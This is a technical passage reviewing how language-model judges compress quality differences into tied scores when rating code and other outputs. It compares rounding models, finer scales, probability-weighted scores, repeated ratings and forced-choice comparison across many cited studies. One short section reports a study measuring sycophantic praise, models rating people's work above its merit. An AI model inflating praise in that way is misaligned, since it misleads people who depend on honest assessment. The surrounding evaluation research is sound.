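The models' explanations give some support to the view that many of the unchanged scores reflect a judgement that the comments weren't important. Before the edit, the 1,080 explanations contained 287 mentions of good documentation, and afterwards only 32, so the models evidently detected that the comments were gone. But mentions of missing documentation rose only from 17 to 64, so few of the explanations treated the loss as a flaw. Some of the original comments were also poor. The explanations had called comments unprofessional 35 times, and the edit removed that fault. This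 evidence isn't conclusive, because explanations limited to 450 characters may leave out minor complaints.

The readability classifier, by contrast, gave 11 of the 12 classes a lower score. But that score depends partly on how many words the comments share with the code, so removing the comments was bound to affect it.

There is much less doubt about the confusing names. It is hard to argue that a method renamed after a vegetable is just as readable, so the 12 unchanged scores are probably mistakes. Four of them came from Llama 3.1-8B, and four were for the shortest class, which has 48 lines. GPT-4o changed its score for nine classes here but for only one after comment removal, so it wasn't simply repeating its original scores.

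An unchanged score is defensible for the smell fixes. The classifier's scores barely moved either, and Simões and Venson conclude that fixing code smells doesn't guarantee better readability. The original scores were also already fairly high, with every model rating every original class above 60. A ceiling could have hidden a small improvement, but the study contains no evidence that readability improved.

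Fetanat describes a score that barely changed when it clearly should have fallen, though the case concerns correctness. Between two runs of the same evaluation, the share of one model's answers that Python could not parse rose from 0.4% to 67%, while the score based on a judge's verdicts fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. The drop was small in large part because a problem counted as solved if the judge approved any one of 32 answers. In a separate check, adding a surplus bracket to between 10% and 60% of another model's answers moved the score by at most 0.24 points, even though the bracket made those answers obviously worse.

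### Differences between judges

Compression depends heavily on which model does the judging. Son and colleagues had two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba rate solutions to research-level mathematics problems, not code, using the same prompt and ten-point scale. Histograms show that the GPT-OSS scores were spread over most of the scale, while the Qwen scores clustered near 10, especially those from the larger model. Describing the levels of a scale doesn't by itself prevent a ceiling effect.

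The pile-up hurt the ranking less than the histogram suggests. With ties counted as half, the larger Qwen judge scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 69% of the time, compared with 71% for the larger GPT-OSS judge. This is probably because the scores were averaged over 64 repeats, so two solutions that would both get a 10 in most single runs can still differ, with averages such as 9.6 and 9.8. A developer who asks for only one rating wouldn't have that advantage.

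Scores can also cluster at both ends of the scale. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports that a GPT model's marks were spread fairly evenly, while those from Gemini and GLM tended towards the extremes. In one version of the test, GLM gave 295 answers a mark of 0% and 361 answers a mark of about 90%. Many exam answers may simply be right or wrong, so two peaks don't necessarily indicate compression.

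Amin and colleagues measured the distribution of judges' ratings for code, again for correctness, using contest programs. The judges gave a probability that each program would pass, and one of them used only eight different values for all 517 submissions. Of the 99 cut-offs from 1% to 99% for accepting programs, only six made any difference for the most compressed judge. The researchers also inserted single defects into working programs and compared how the judges reacted to these and to harmless edits. Claude and Gemini had been about equally good at predicting the contest results, but Claude was better at detecting the inserted defects, scoring 0.84 to Gemini's 0.75. A judge's general accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will rate a matched pair.

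Even a single judge can compress differences in one part of the scale and exaggerate them in another. Asjad had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the readability of decompiled code from 1 to 5, before and after another model cleaned it up. For overall usefulness, the raw code averaged 1.46 and the cleaned-up code 4.89, so the ratings clearly separated the two. But the cleaned-up code scored near the top even when Asjad had scrambled the names in the input, which left almost no room to distinguish one cleaned-up version from another. There would be just as little room to distinguish two well-written versions of a program that differ only in coupling.

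A human rater who scored 20 of the same pairs also preferred the cleaned-up code, but by 1.25 points compared with the judge's 3.45. They disagreed mostly about how bad the raw code was. The rater was a volunteer with no reverse engineering experience, so the judge may have been more accurate. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 for clarity of names and 0.91 for usefulness of comments, but only 0.37 for structural clarity, the part of the rubric closest to design.

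## Why scores cluster and what a better rating procedure recovers

How often rounding hides a difference between two designs depends on the size of the difference, the judge's consistency and the spacing of the scale. A simple model quantifies these three factors and provides a baseline for comparing the remedies.

### A model of rounding

Suppose a judge forms an impression of each order module on a continuous scale before it writes a score. Its impressions average 8.9 for the separated version and 8.6 for OrderManager, and they vary independently from reading to reading with a standard deviation of 0.3. The judge rounds each impression to the nearest whole number to get the score. "Impression" here stands for whatever determines the score and isn't meant to describe how language models work internally.

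The separated version gets a 9 when its impression falls between 8.5 and 9.5, which happens 88.6% of the time. It gets an 8 in 9.1% of readings and a 10 in 2.3%. OrderManager's average lies just above the boundary at 8.5, so it gets a 9 in 62.9% of readings and an 8 in 36.9%. Multiplying these percentages gives the chance of each pair of scores:

| Separated version | OrderManager | Chance | Result |
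|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 55.8% | Equal |
| 8 | 8 | 3.4% | Equal |
| 9 | 8 | 32.7% | Right order |
| 10 | 9 or 8 | 2.3% | Right order |
| 8 | 9 | 5.7% | Wrong order |
| Any other combination | | 0.1% | Mostly wrong order |

In total, 59% of pairs get equal ratings, 35% get the right order and 6% get the wrong one. The tie-adjusted accuracy is 65%.

A direct comparison of the same impressions involves no rounding. The difference between them averages 0.3 and has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. Zero lies 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71 standard deviations below the average, so with a normal distribution the separated version makes the stronger impression 76% of the time. This is Thurstone's case of two specimens one unit apart. Rounding therefore lowers the judge's accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

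The separated version made the stronger impression in 69% of the tied pairs, but that information is lost when both versions round to the same score. When the scores differ, the judge is right 86% of the time, which is better than direct comparison, because the differences that remain after rounding tend to be large. Testers shouldn't expect the same accuracy on the pairs the judge tied.

The rate of equal ratings also depends on where the two impressions fall. With the same gap of 0.3, the judge gives equal ratings 43% of the time when the impressions average 8.65 and 8.35, on either side of the boundary at 8.5, and 75% of the time when they average 9.15 and 8.85. An equal rating is therefore a poor measure of how similar two designs seemed to the judge.

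Consistency makes the problem worse. If the standard deviation is 0.05 instead of 0.3, 98% of the ratings are equal, even though a direct comparison would almost never be wrong. A judge that always gives the same code the same score looks reliable, but its scores may show fewer of the differences between designs than an erratic judge's scores.

The averages and noise in this model are illustrative, not measured. The model assumes that the judge detects the difference and uses every whole number near its impression. Each of the other proposed causes of clustering conflicts with one of these assumptions.

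### Nothing to compare with

A judge that sees only one version may have no reference for what a better one would look like. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, studied this problem in people. Participants said how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both (joint evaluation) offered more for the larger one. People who saw only one (separate evaluation) offered more for the one in good condition. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.

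Coupling may be hard to judge in isolation, like a dictionary's number of entries, while a bad variable name is easy to judge, like a torn cover. This would fit Simões and Venson's readability experiment, in which vegetable names lowered nearly every score and fixing code smells made almost no difference, although those fixes may not have improved the code much. Hsee's result suggests that separate evaluation can reverse an order as well as flatten it. A judge might score a neatly formatted god class above a well-separated but untidy design when rating each alone, but prefer the untidy design when it sees both.

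For language models, the closest evidence concerns chat answers. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. The preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Two judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that most answers "seem strong in isolation", but they didn't test this explanation, and many rejected answers may have been almost as good as the preferred ones.

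If the judge detects a difference between two programs but rounds both to the same score, a better way of reading its scores can recover the difference. If it detects the difference only when it sees both programs together, reanalyzing single ratings won't help. One way to find out is to include the same reference program, with its score, in every single-rating prompt. If ties become less common and the resulting ranking is usually right, the lack of a reference point was part of the problem.

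### Favourite numbers

The model also assumes that the judge uses the scale it is offered. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the range of the scale. The answers came from six sets of tasks, including programming problems judged on correctness. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of its 2,284 ratings, though many of the answers may have deserved it. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0 (58.5% of ratings), which is below the maximum.

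On that scale, a 7.0 equals 80 out of 100, so an answer could lose 20 points because the judge favoured a round number. The effect nearly disappeared on a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, because the number the judge favoured there, 2.0, was almost the maximum. Odd boundaries cause trouble only when a familiar number lies near the top of the scale but clearly below it.

Scores still cluster on a scale of 0 to 100. In Landesberg's study of chat answers, the GPT-5 judge used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. When Landesberg rounded the scores to 20 levels, the share of tied pairs rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%, and the judge still captured 20.7% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. Rounding also left the results essentially unchanged on three other collections of answers.

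Landesberg takes this as evidence that coarse scoring is only part of the problem, but the test can't establish that because the original scores were already about as coarse as the rounded ones. Rounding 85 to the nearest five, for example, leaves it unchanged. To measure the effect of coarseness, a tester needs to start with finer scores, such as averages over many possible scores.

### Training that rewards praise

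Developers train chat models partly on the answers that people prefer. If people prefer encouraging feedback, an assistant could learn to call most work good. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measures how often models praise people more than their work deserves. On moral reasoning tasks, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The behaviour was concentrated in tasks that involve interpreting social situations, so the rates could be much lower for code review. The results also don't establish that training is the cause.

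Other judges are too harsh. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares models with human examiners on 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B was the only judge more lenient than the examiners, by 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, scoring 189 points below them. Judges' scores were also too low on average in the benchmark that scored programs by the work left before release.

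The essay scores still bunched together. On average, the judges gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the examiners did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this pattern may come from the examiners, because an essay that got an unusually high mark from them was probably a little lucky, and almost any second marker would give it less. But the example shows that scores can be compressed without being inflated.

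Inflation compresses scores when it pushes both versions against a ceiling, but not necessarily otherwise. In the rounding model, adding half a point to both impressions leaves the rate of equal ratings at 59% if the judge can give a 10. If the judge never goes above 9, the same half point raises the rate from 61% to 98%.

In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) compared models before and after a developer had trained them to follow instructions. Katz measured the surprisal of each possible score rather than asking the models to write one. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a score, so the least surprising score is also the most likely. The test material included 30 pairs of statements that shared key phrases, one figurative and one literal. In one pair, the figurative statement described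 words that "hung in the air" and the literal one described a banner that hung in the air. A model separated a pair if its most likely score for metaphor was higher for the figurative statement than for the literal one.

On a five-point scale, the untuned 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 separated 95.0% of the pairs and the tuned version 66.7%. Katz suggests that tuning may introduce response biases that distort the scores. The other comparisons between the two models don't show a consistent loss:

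| Task | Measure | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor, five-point scale | Pairs separated | 95.0% | 66.7% |
| Metaphor, nine-point scale | Pairs separated | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Strength of causal claims | Correct side of the midpoint | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| Labelling survey answers | Correct labels | 67.5% | 75.0% |

The metaphor test counted ties as failures, so the tuned model's 66.7% could reflect compression, wrong orderings or both. Training a model to follow instructions differs from training it to praise, and none of the tasks involved code. The study supports the idea that tuning can change how a model uses a scale, but not that it makes the model generous or generally worse at telling things apart.

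### Finer scales

The rounding model predicts how much each change to the rating procedure should help, if rounding is the only problem:

| Procedure | Equal ratings | Tie-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One rating in whole points | 59% | 65% |
| One rating in half points | 34% | 72% |
| One rating in tenths | 7% | 76% |
| Average of five ratings in whole points | 16% | 86% |

Finer scales do reduce ties in practice, but with much less benefit. Girrbach and colleagues asked the same 12 judges for ratings on a five-point and a ten-point scale and compared the resulting order with GPT-4's preferences. Averaging their published figures over the judges gives these results:

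| Result for a pair of answers | Five-point scale | Ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 53% | 36% |
| Same order as GPT-4 | 34% | 43% |
| Opposite order | 13% | 21% |
| Tie-adjusted accuracy | 60% | 61% |

On average, the longer scale broke about a third of the ties, but it created nearly as many disagreements with GPT-4 as agreements. The results varied by judge. Llama 3 70B gained about three points of tie-adjusted accuracy. InternLM2.5 20B cut its ties from 69% to 34% of pairs but still did barely better than guessing, so its equal ratings had concealed little information about which item in a pair was better. GPT-4's preferences are an imperfect standard, but if the ties were simply due to rounding, the longer scale should still have produced a clearer improvement.

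A larger range may not even reduce ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared nine-point and 99-point scales, again for chat answers. With each judge's most likely score as the rating, ties fell from 35% of pairs on the nine-point scale to 24% on the 99-point scale for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. In Katz's metaphor test, going from five points to nine lowered the untuned model's success rate from 95% to 70%.

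Some evidence also favours finer scales. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten models' ratings of the sentiment or toxicity of sentences with averages from 10 or 15 people. Scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 gave an average error of 0.44 points after conversion to a seven-point scale, compared with 0.55 for the coarser scales. Some of that improvement is arithmetic, since a judge limited to whole numbers can't match a human average of 4.6. The error also measures how close ratings are to the human average, and a judge can get closer without ordering similar items any better.

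### Averaging over the possible scores

Before a judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to every token (a word, a number, or part of one) that could come next. The usual procedure keeps only the most likely score. The alternative multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results.

In the rounding model, the most likely score is 9 for both order modules. But the probability of a 9 is 89% for the separated version and only 63% for OrderManager, which has a 37% chance of an 8. The probability-weighted average scores, 8.93 and 8.63, recover almost all of the original 0.3 gap, even though the judge can only write whole numbers. Averaging works only if the judge's probabilities reflect how close it came to giving another score.

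Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two procedures on chat answers in 120 combinations of judge, task and prompt, and the average was more accurate in 92. On RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs with a known preference, judges rated each answer separately, without explanation. Using the average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, counting a tie as half correct.

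The results for tied pairs are the most relevant to the two nines. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for two answers were tied on the nine-point scale, the averages picked the preferred answer 72% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 69%. The rounding model also gives 69%, but only by coincidence, since its numbers were chosen for illustration. In both the results and the model, a tied pair can contain a usable difference.

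Asking the judge to explain its score before giving it may remove that difference. GPT-4o's probabilities were more concentrated after a written explanation, with a standard deviation of 0.039 instead of 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that has just argued for a 9 will almost certainly write 9. For rating tasks, the averages were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Explaining first reduced accuracy substantially for Llama-3.1-8B but only slightly for GPT-4o, whose accuracy on RewardBench was 87.4% with an explanation and 88.0% without.

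Girrbach and colleagues found a similar benefit for some models and a serious failure for others. The table gives average accuracy over ten sets of answer pairs, with ties broken at random:

| Judge | Written score out of 10 | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% |

Prometheus, a model trained for judging, failed altogether because it didn't reply in the required form. For Qwen3 14B, the researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations, and it reached 78%. The model therefore contained information about quality that its score probabilities didn't reflect, although the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

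A tester should check the method on control pairs before relying on it, because it can make a judge worse. It also requires access to the probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show, so developers using one can only ask again.

### Repeating the rating

The mean of repeated ratings approximates the same average without direct access to the score probabilities, because more likely scores appear more often. This method depends on variation between ratings, even though that variation looks like a defect.

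In the rounding model, averaging five ratings of each version cuts the share of ties from 59% to 16% and raises tie-adjusted accuracy from 65% to 86%. That beats the 76% accuracy of a single direct comparison, but only because the judge has read each version five times. The majority verdict of five direct comparisons would be right 91% of the time. A test that compares an average of many ratings with one forced choice, or a single rating with many forced choices, therefore partly measures the effect of extra readings.

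Landesberg tried five ratings per answer on 500 prompts with four answers each. At least two answers shared the highest score in 99% of cases with one rating, and in 29% with the average of five. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the newly broken ties didn't lead to a better choice. Averaging removes errors that change from one rating to the next, but a judge that consistently overrates long answers will still overrate them in the average.

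Much of the small gain was possible with fewer ratings. Landesberg simulated a procedure that rated every answer once and asked again only when the top two were close. It reached 51.0% with about eight ratings per prompt instead of 20. A tester could similarly save money by repeating only the tied pairs, but should still report how many pairs were tied at first.

Some judges vary too little for repetition to help. In Simões and Venson's readability experiment, the ten ratings of a class were usually identical, so averaging them usually gave the same score as a single rating. Other judges vary a lot. Of the judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested, the most stable gave their most common score for an answer 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable only 40% to 50%. The researchers used a setting that makes the model's output more random, which is worth doing when the repeats are meant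 to break ties.

### Describing the levels

Describing each level of a scale gives a judge the missing reference point more directly than a longer scale does. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a short prompt with longer ones that included examples, the longest of which also described each level. For toxicity, agreement with human raters rose from 0.910 to 0.941 (the maximum is 1), and the average bias fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. For sentiment, where the human raters agreed with each other more, the longer prompts made almost no difference. Design quality is probably more like toxicity, since experts often disagree about it. The longest prompt also contained more examples and a step-by-step procedure, so the descriptions may not account for all of the improvement.

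The wording for the top level needs particular care. When Kim and colleagues had a judge score programming answers on an awkward scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 93.7% of the scores shifted by more than 10 points out of 100 relative to the 0–5 scale. Telling the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer reduced that share to 28.6%, while listing the permitted scores reduced it only to 81.1%.

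The same instruction could make a ceiling effect worse. The judge gave the maximum to 11.4% of the programming answers with the list of permitted scores, and to 65.7% when the prompt linked the maximum to excellent work. This is reasonable for correctness, because two correct programs should both get full marks, but for design, "excellent" may describe both order modules. A top level that states what a typical change should involve, as in the maintainability scale above, leaves more room to separate them. Before the main run, a tester can check the top level by rating a few programs that experts consider better than anything in the set. If those programs score no higher than the test pairs, the top level is too easy to reach.

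### Recalibrating the scores

Correcting the scores afterwards can compensate for a judge that is too generous on average, but it can't separate two designs that received the same score. For example, a team whose judge never scores below 7 might convert 7, 8 and 9 to 2, 5 and 9. This is a monotone recalibration, which changes the scores but never reverses their order. Two designs that both scored 7 would now both score 2.

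Landesberg confirmed this with a method that learns the best monotone conversion from labelled examples. GPT-5's scores ordered 66.3% of unequal pairs correctly before recalibration and 66.5% after. Across five judges, recalibration improved the overall correlation with the reference scores by about 23% on average but did not improve the choice between answers. A judge can therefore do much better on a standard accuracy report and still tie the same pairs.

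Landesberg also let the recalibration use the length of each answer. This broke many ties, because two answers with the same score rarely have the same length. But it didn't break them according to quality, and the share of pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 percentage points on average. Adding length would be worse in a test of code design, because many design edits change the length. The recalibrated score might then depend more on the mix of edits in the test set than on the judge.

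### The probability of the code itself

Another approach is to measure the probability a model assigns to a program, given the task description. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared this probability with explicit scores on HumanEval-X, a benchmark of programming problems. The explicit scores failed to distinguish correct solutions from copies with minimal mutations, while the probabilities separated the two consistently. On model-written code, the explicit scores worked well, especially those from larger judges, and the probabilities worked less well.

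Each mutated copy and its original resemble a matched pair because they differ in one small respect. The explicit scores evidently didn't reflect a difference that the same kind of model responded to in another way. But these pairs differ in correctness, and explicit scores sometimes do reflect such changes. The four judges that Amin and colleagues tested lowered a contest program's estimated chance of passing by 0.49 to 0.69 on average when a mutation broke it, and by less than 0.1 after harmless edits. The two studies used different judges, programs and questions, so it's unclear which difference explains the contrast.

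A model can assign a high probability to a badly designed program because similar code was common in its training data. Random mutations usually make code less typical, so probability is well suited to detecting them, but design flaws can be very typical. For example, many working programs contain a class that creates its own payment gateway, and a model might assign that version a higher probability than a better design. Tests of design that use probability should therefore include pairs in which the better version is less typical.

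## What forced choice finds in pairs that were rated equal

The rating procedures above detect some differences between versions that were rated equal, but the judge sees only one version at a time. In a forced choice, the judge sees both versions, which tests whether it can tell them apart.

### Asking for the choice

The forced choice should differ from the single rating only in showing two versions and requiring a choice. The tester keeps the same pairs, the same judge and settings, and the same information about the program and its maintainers. For the `Checkout` pair, the prompt might read:

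> Both versions below take payment for an order in an online shop. Experienced developers will maintain the code. Which version is easier to change and test? Consider how many places a typical change affects and whether each part is testable alone. Answer A or B. You must choose one, even if the difference is small.

The two considerations come from the maintainability scale in the rating prompt. Asking for "the better code" might lead the judge to choose the shorter or faster version over the more maintainable one. A judge that wrote an analysis before giving its score should also write one before choosing.

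The labels need to be neutral, such as "Version A" and "Version B", because "original" and "refactored" reveal which version is supposed to be better. File names can do the same. The prompt also shouldn't mention the earlier ratings, because being told that it gave both versions a 9 may bias the judge toward an answer consistent with those ratings. Each question goes into a fresh conversation.

The tester then asks every question again with the two versions in the opposite order and averages the two results. A judge that always picks the first version is right in one of the two orders, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

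Some judges will reply that the versions are equally good even when told to choose one. The tester needs a rule for this beforehand, such as asking once more and counting a second refusal as half correct. Dropping these pairs would remove the ones the judge found hardest and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

The judge makes a forced choice on every pair, including those it rated unequally. The unequal pairs show how well it chooses when its scores already differ, which gives a baseline for the tied pairs.

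### Accuracy on the tied pairs

The key measure is choice accuracy on the pairs that were rated equal. Suppose a judge rates 100 pairs and gives both versions the same rating in 60 of them. In the forced choice, it picks the better version in 45 of those 60 pairs and in 36 of the other 40. Its accuracy on the tied pairs is 75%. Its overall accuracy is 81%, but that includes the 40 pairs that the ratings had already separated.

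Accuracy near 50% would mean that seeing both versions didn't help, at least for differences of that size. Accuracy could also fall well below 50%. If a judge chose the `Checkout` class with fewer constructor parameters every time, for example, it could be detecting the difference but choosing the opposite of the label.

Even at 75%, the judge may have recognised the better version in far fewer than 75% of the pairs, because guesses are right half the time. If it recognises the better version in a share *d* of the pairs and guesses in the rest, then:

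accuracy = d + (1 − d) / 2, so d = 2 × accuracy − 1

At 75% accuracy, *d* is 50%. The formula assumes that the judge never firmly prefers the worse version. If the judge sometimes does, it must recognise the better one more often to reach the same accuracy.

When the tester has collected several ratings of each version, "equal" needs a definition. It can mean that a pair tied on the first rating or that it tied on every run. The first definition matches what a developer who asks only once would see, but it includes some pairs that tied by chance and would get a 9 and an 8 the next time. The second is stricter. Both are worth reporting, as long as the tester chooses the main definition before looking at the forced-choice results.

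Only the tied pairs count towards this result, so the full set has to be larger than the number of tied pairs needed. If 60% of pairs tie, it takes 50 pairs to get 30 tied ones, and about 670 to get the 400 needed to detect an accuracy of 57%. As in the rounding model, accuracy will normally be lower on tied pairs than on the rest.

### Correct and incorrect programs

Jiang and colleagues published some of the most detailed figures for code, although they tested correctness. They had models write several solutions to each of 1,055 competition problems and ran the problems' tests. They dropped problems where every solution passed or every solution failed, then paired a randomly chosen solution that passed every test with one that failed at least one. This produced 2,103 pairs. Two further tasks, repairing faulty code and writing test cases, brought the benchmark to 5,352 pairs, but the comparison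 with single ratings covers only the first task.

The paired prompt was a true forced choice. It told the judge to write its own solution first and then choose the better of the two programs, with no ties allowed, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders. Ten judges also rated the programs one at a time from 1 to 5, and gave equal ratings to between 37% and 60% of pairs. The table shows four of them:

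| Judge | Right order | Wrong order | Equal ratings | Tie-adjusted accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 7% | 47% | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 11% | 49% | 64% | 75% |
| R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 33% | 31% | 37% | 51% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 31% | 47% | 45% | 67% |

The tie-adjusted figures are not in the paper but follow from its results. In single ratings, Qwen3-32B put 39.5% of pairs in the right order and gave tied ratings to 49.2%, so counting half the ties as correct gives 64.1%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ordered 21.1% correctly and tied 47.5%, which gives 44.8%. All ten judges did better in the forced choice, averaging 71% compared with 60% for single ratings.

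The rating percentages correspond to 1,011 pairs, the number that came from three of the seven models that wrote solutions, while the forced-choice percentages cover all 2,103. This difference matters little, because Jiang and colleagues also give five of the judges' forced-choice results on those three models' solutions, and these differ from the full results by about two points at most.

Ties accounted for most of QwQ-32B's failures, since it was right on 86% of the pairs it rated differently. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right on only 40% of such pairs, so ties were not its main problem, and a finer scale might just have produced more wrong orderings. Yet it chose correctly 67% of the time when it was shown both programs.

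What the results leave out is accuracy on the tied pairs, and the overall figures can't settle it. Suppose Qwen3-32B, in the forced choice, was right on the unequal pairs as often as its ratings were, which was 78% of the time. It must then have been right on about 72% of the tied pairs to reach 75% overall. But if it was right on every unequal pair, it was right on only 49% of the tied ones, which is guessing. The general formula for this lower limit is:

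minimum accuracy on tied pairs = (forced-choice accuracy − share of unequal pairs) / share of tied pairs

None of the ten judges has a lower limit clearly above 50%. The pessimistic reading isn't far-fetched, either. Qwen3-32B chose correctly in 98% of the easy pairs, 87% of the medium ones and 47% of the hard ones, which make up about two fifths of the set. If the ties fell mainly on the hard pairs, its accuracy on tied pairs would be around 55%. (The researchers defined difficulty by how many strong judges got a pair right, so a low score on the hard pairs is partly built in.)

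There is also reason to expect different results for design than for correctness. Two programs that give different outputs for the same input can't both be correct, so a judge comparing them can look for such an input and work out which program is wrong. The two versions in a matched design pair behave alike, so the judge can't use this method. But they differ in only a few lines, which makes the relevant difference easier to find than in two independent solutions to a competition problem, which may have nothing in common.

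### Pairs of text

Landesberg does report accuracy on tied pairs, for chat answers. GPT-5 first scored each answer alone from 0 to 100 and later saw 7,000 pairs of the same answers side by side. The paired prompt let it answer A, B or TIE, so this was not a strict forced choice. The judge hardly used the third option:

| | Single ratings | Paired verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings or tie verdicts | 59.8% | 3.9% |
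| Accuracy on the remaining pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Tie-adjusted accuracy | 60.5% | 80.6% |

In 3,662 pairs, the ratings had tied but the reference scores favoured one answer. Shown both answers, GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. By the formula above, a judge would be right that often if it recognised the better answer in 57% of the pairs and guessed in the rest. Accuracy rose steadily with the gap between the reference scores, from 66.3% for the smallest gaps to 94.1% for the largest. A judge following a habit unrelated to quality wouldn't produce that pattern.

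The overall figures slightly overstate the judge's accuracy because they include 500 control pairs in which one answer is deliberately bad, and GPT-5 got nearly all of those right. If it got every one right in both formats, its tie-adjusted accuracy on the other 6,500 pairs was 57% from single ratings and 79% from paired verdicts, so the gap between the formats remains.

GPT-5's equal ratings were correct for about 520 pairs, where the reference scores were also equal. Showing it both answers together recovered real differences in other pairs, but it must also have named a winner in at least 300 of these 520, because it returned so few ties in total.

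Landesberg concludes that much of the tie problem came from coarse scores and not from an inability to discriminate. It is hard to dispute that GPT-5 could discriminate between the answers in these pairs. But it may have noticed some of the differences only when it saw both answers together, so coarse scores may explain less of the problem than Landesberg concludes. Wang, Zhang and Choi's probability-weighted scores broke 72% of GPT-4o's ties correctly, which suggests that single ratings can contain much of the missing information, but their study used a different judge and different answers.

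*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 pairs of replies that resemble matched pairs of code more closely. Each pair belongs to a long conversation in which an assistant has learnt something about the user. One reply uses that information properly, and the other makes a single planned mistake with it. For example, a user first insists on a fully online degree and later says that a mix of online and classroom teaching is fine. The good reply takes this change into account, while the bad one still excludes every course with classroom teaching. The researchers kept the two replies similar in factual correctness, completeness, detail and style.

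Five judges rated each reply alone from 1 to 5 for how appropriately it used the conversation. They scored the better reply higher in 63.0% of pairs, scored the two equally in 35.9%, and scored the worse reply higher in about 1%. Their accuracy was 81% if each tie counts as half correct. When the same judges saw both replies and had to say which used the conversation more appropriately, they were right 89.0% of the time, averaged over both orders of presentation.

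The pairs rated unequal make up 64.1% of the set, so even if the judges got all of them right in the paired format, they must have been right on at least 69% of the pairs they had rated equal. This lower limit is well above guessing and doesn't depend on any assumption about where their errors fell.

The researchers warn against reading too much into the 89%, because showing the replies together gives the judge an explicit contrast that a single reply doesn't.

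### Twelve perfect scores

One example shows what an equal rating can conceal. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had a model write 16 solutions to each of 131 programming problems and then choose the one it judged best. One problem gives a list of group sizes and a list of elements. For each group, the program must find the first element that divides the group's size exactly.

The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, rated each of its 16 programs separately for correctness and gave 12 of them 10 out of 10. Nine of those 12 were wrong, and one of the four correct programs got a 3. Because 12 programs tied for the top score, the procedure took the first on the list. That program checks every element against every group. It gives the right answers on small examples, but it could need ten billion checks for 100,000 groups and 100,000 elements, and it ran out of time on the large tests.

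When the model compared the programs two at a time, the winning program first recorded where each element occurs, then looked up only the divisors of each group's size. For a group of size 10,000, it only has to try the numbers up to 100. It passed all the tests.

Unlike most pairs in this literature, these two programs produce the same output and differ mainly in the efficiency of the algorithm, which makes them a little like a matched pair. But efficiency is not the same as maintainability, and the tests treated the slow program as incorrect.

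The comparison was not a forced choice either. The prompt asked for a score from 1 to 10 for each of the two programs, and equal scores counted as a tie. The model made 48 comparisons out of a possible 120, and each program's final score was a weighted share of wins:

μᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼvᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, 0.1)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores the two programs received in a comparison, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if program i won, 0.5 if it tied and 0 if it lost. A win by 9 to 3 has a weight of 0.67, and a win by 9 to 8 has a weight of 0.11. The efficient program finished with 0.917 out of 1.

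The judge therefore used the same ten-point scale in both formats. If rounding alone explained the ties, two programs that both deserved a 10 would still have received a 10 each when the judge saw them together. The result better fits the idea that a judge needs something to compare a program with. But the comparisons had another advantage, because each program took part in six on average and received only one rating.

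Singh and colleagues tried to allow for that extra work by giving each method a total of 64 model calls for writing and checking programs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's final choices were correct for about 45% of problems with paired comparisons and about 33% with single ratings. But with single ratings, the spare calls went to writing and rating 16 more programs, not to rating the same programs again. Comparisons were therefore the better use of the calls, but the experiment didn't test how much repeated ratings would have closed the gap.

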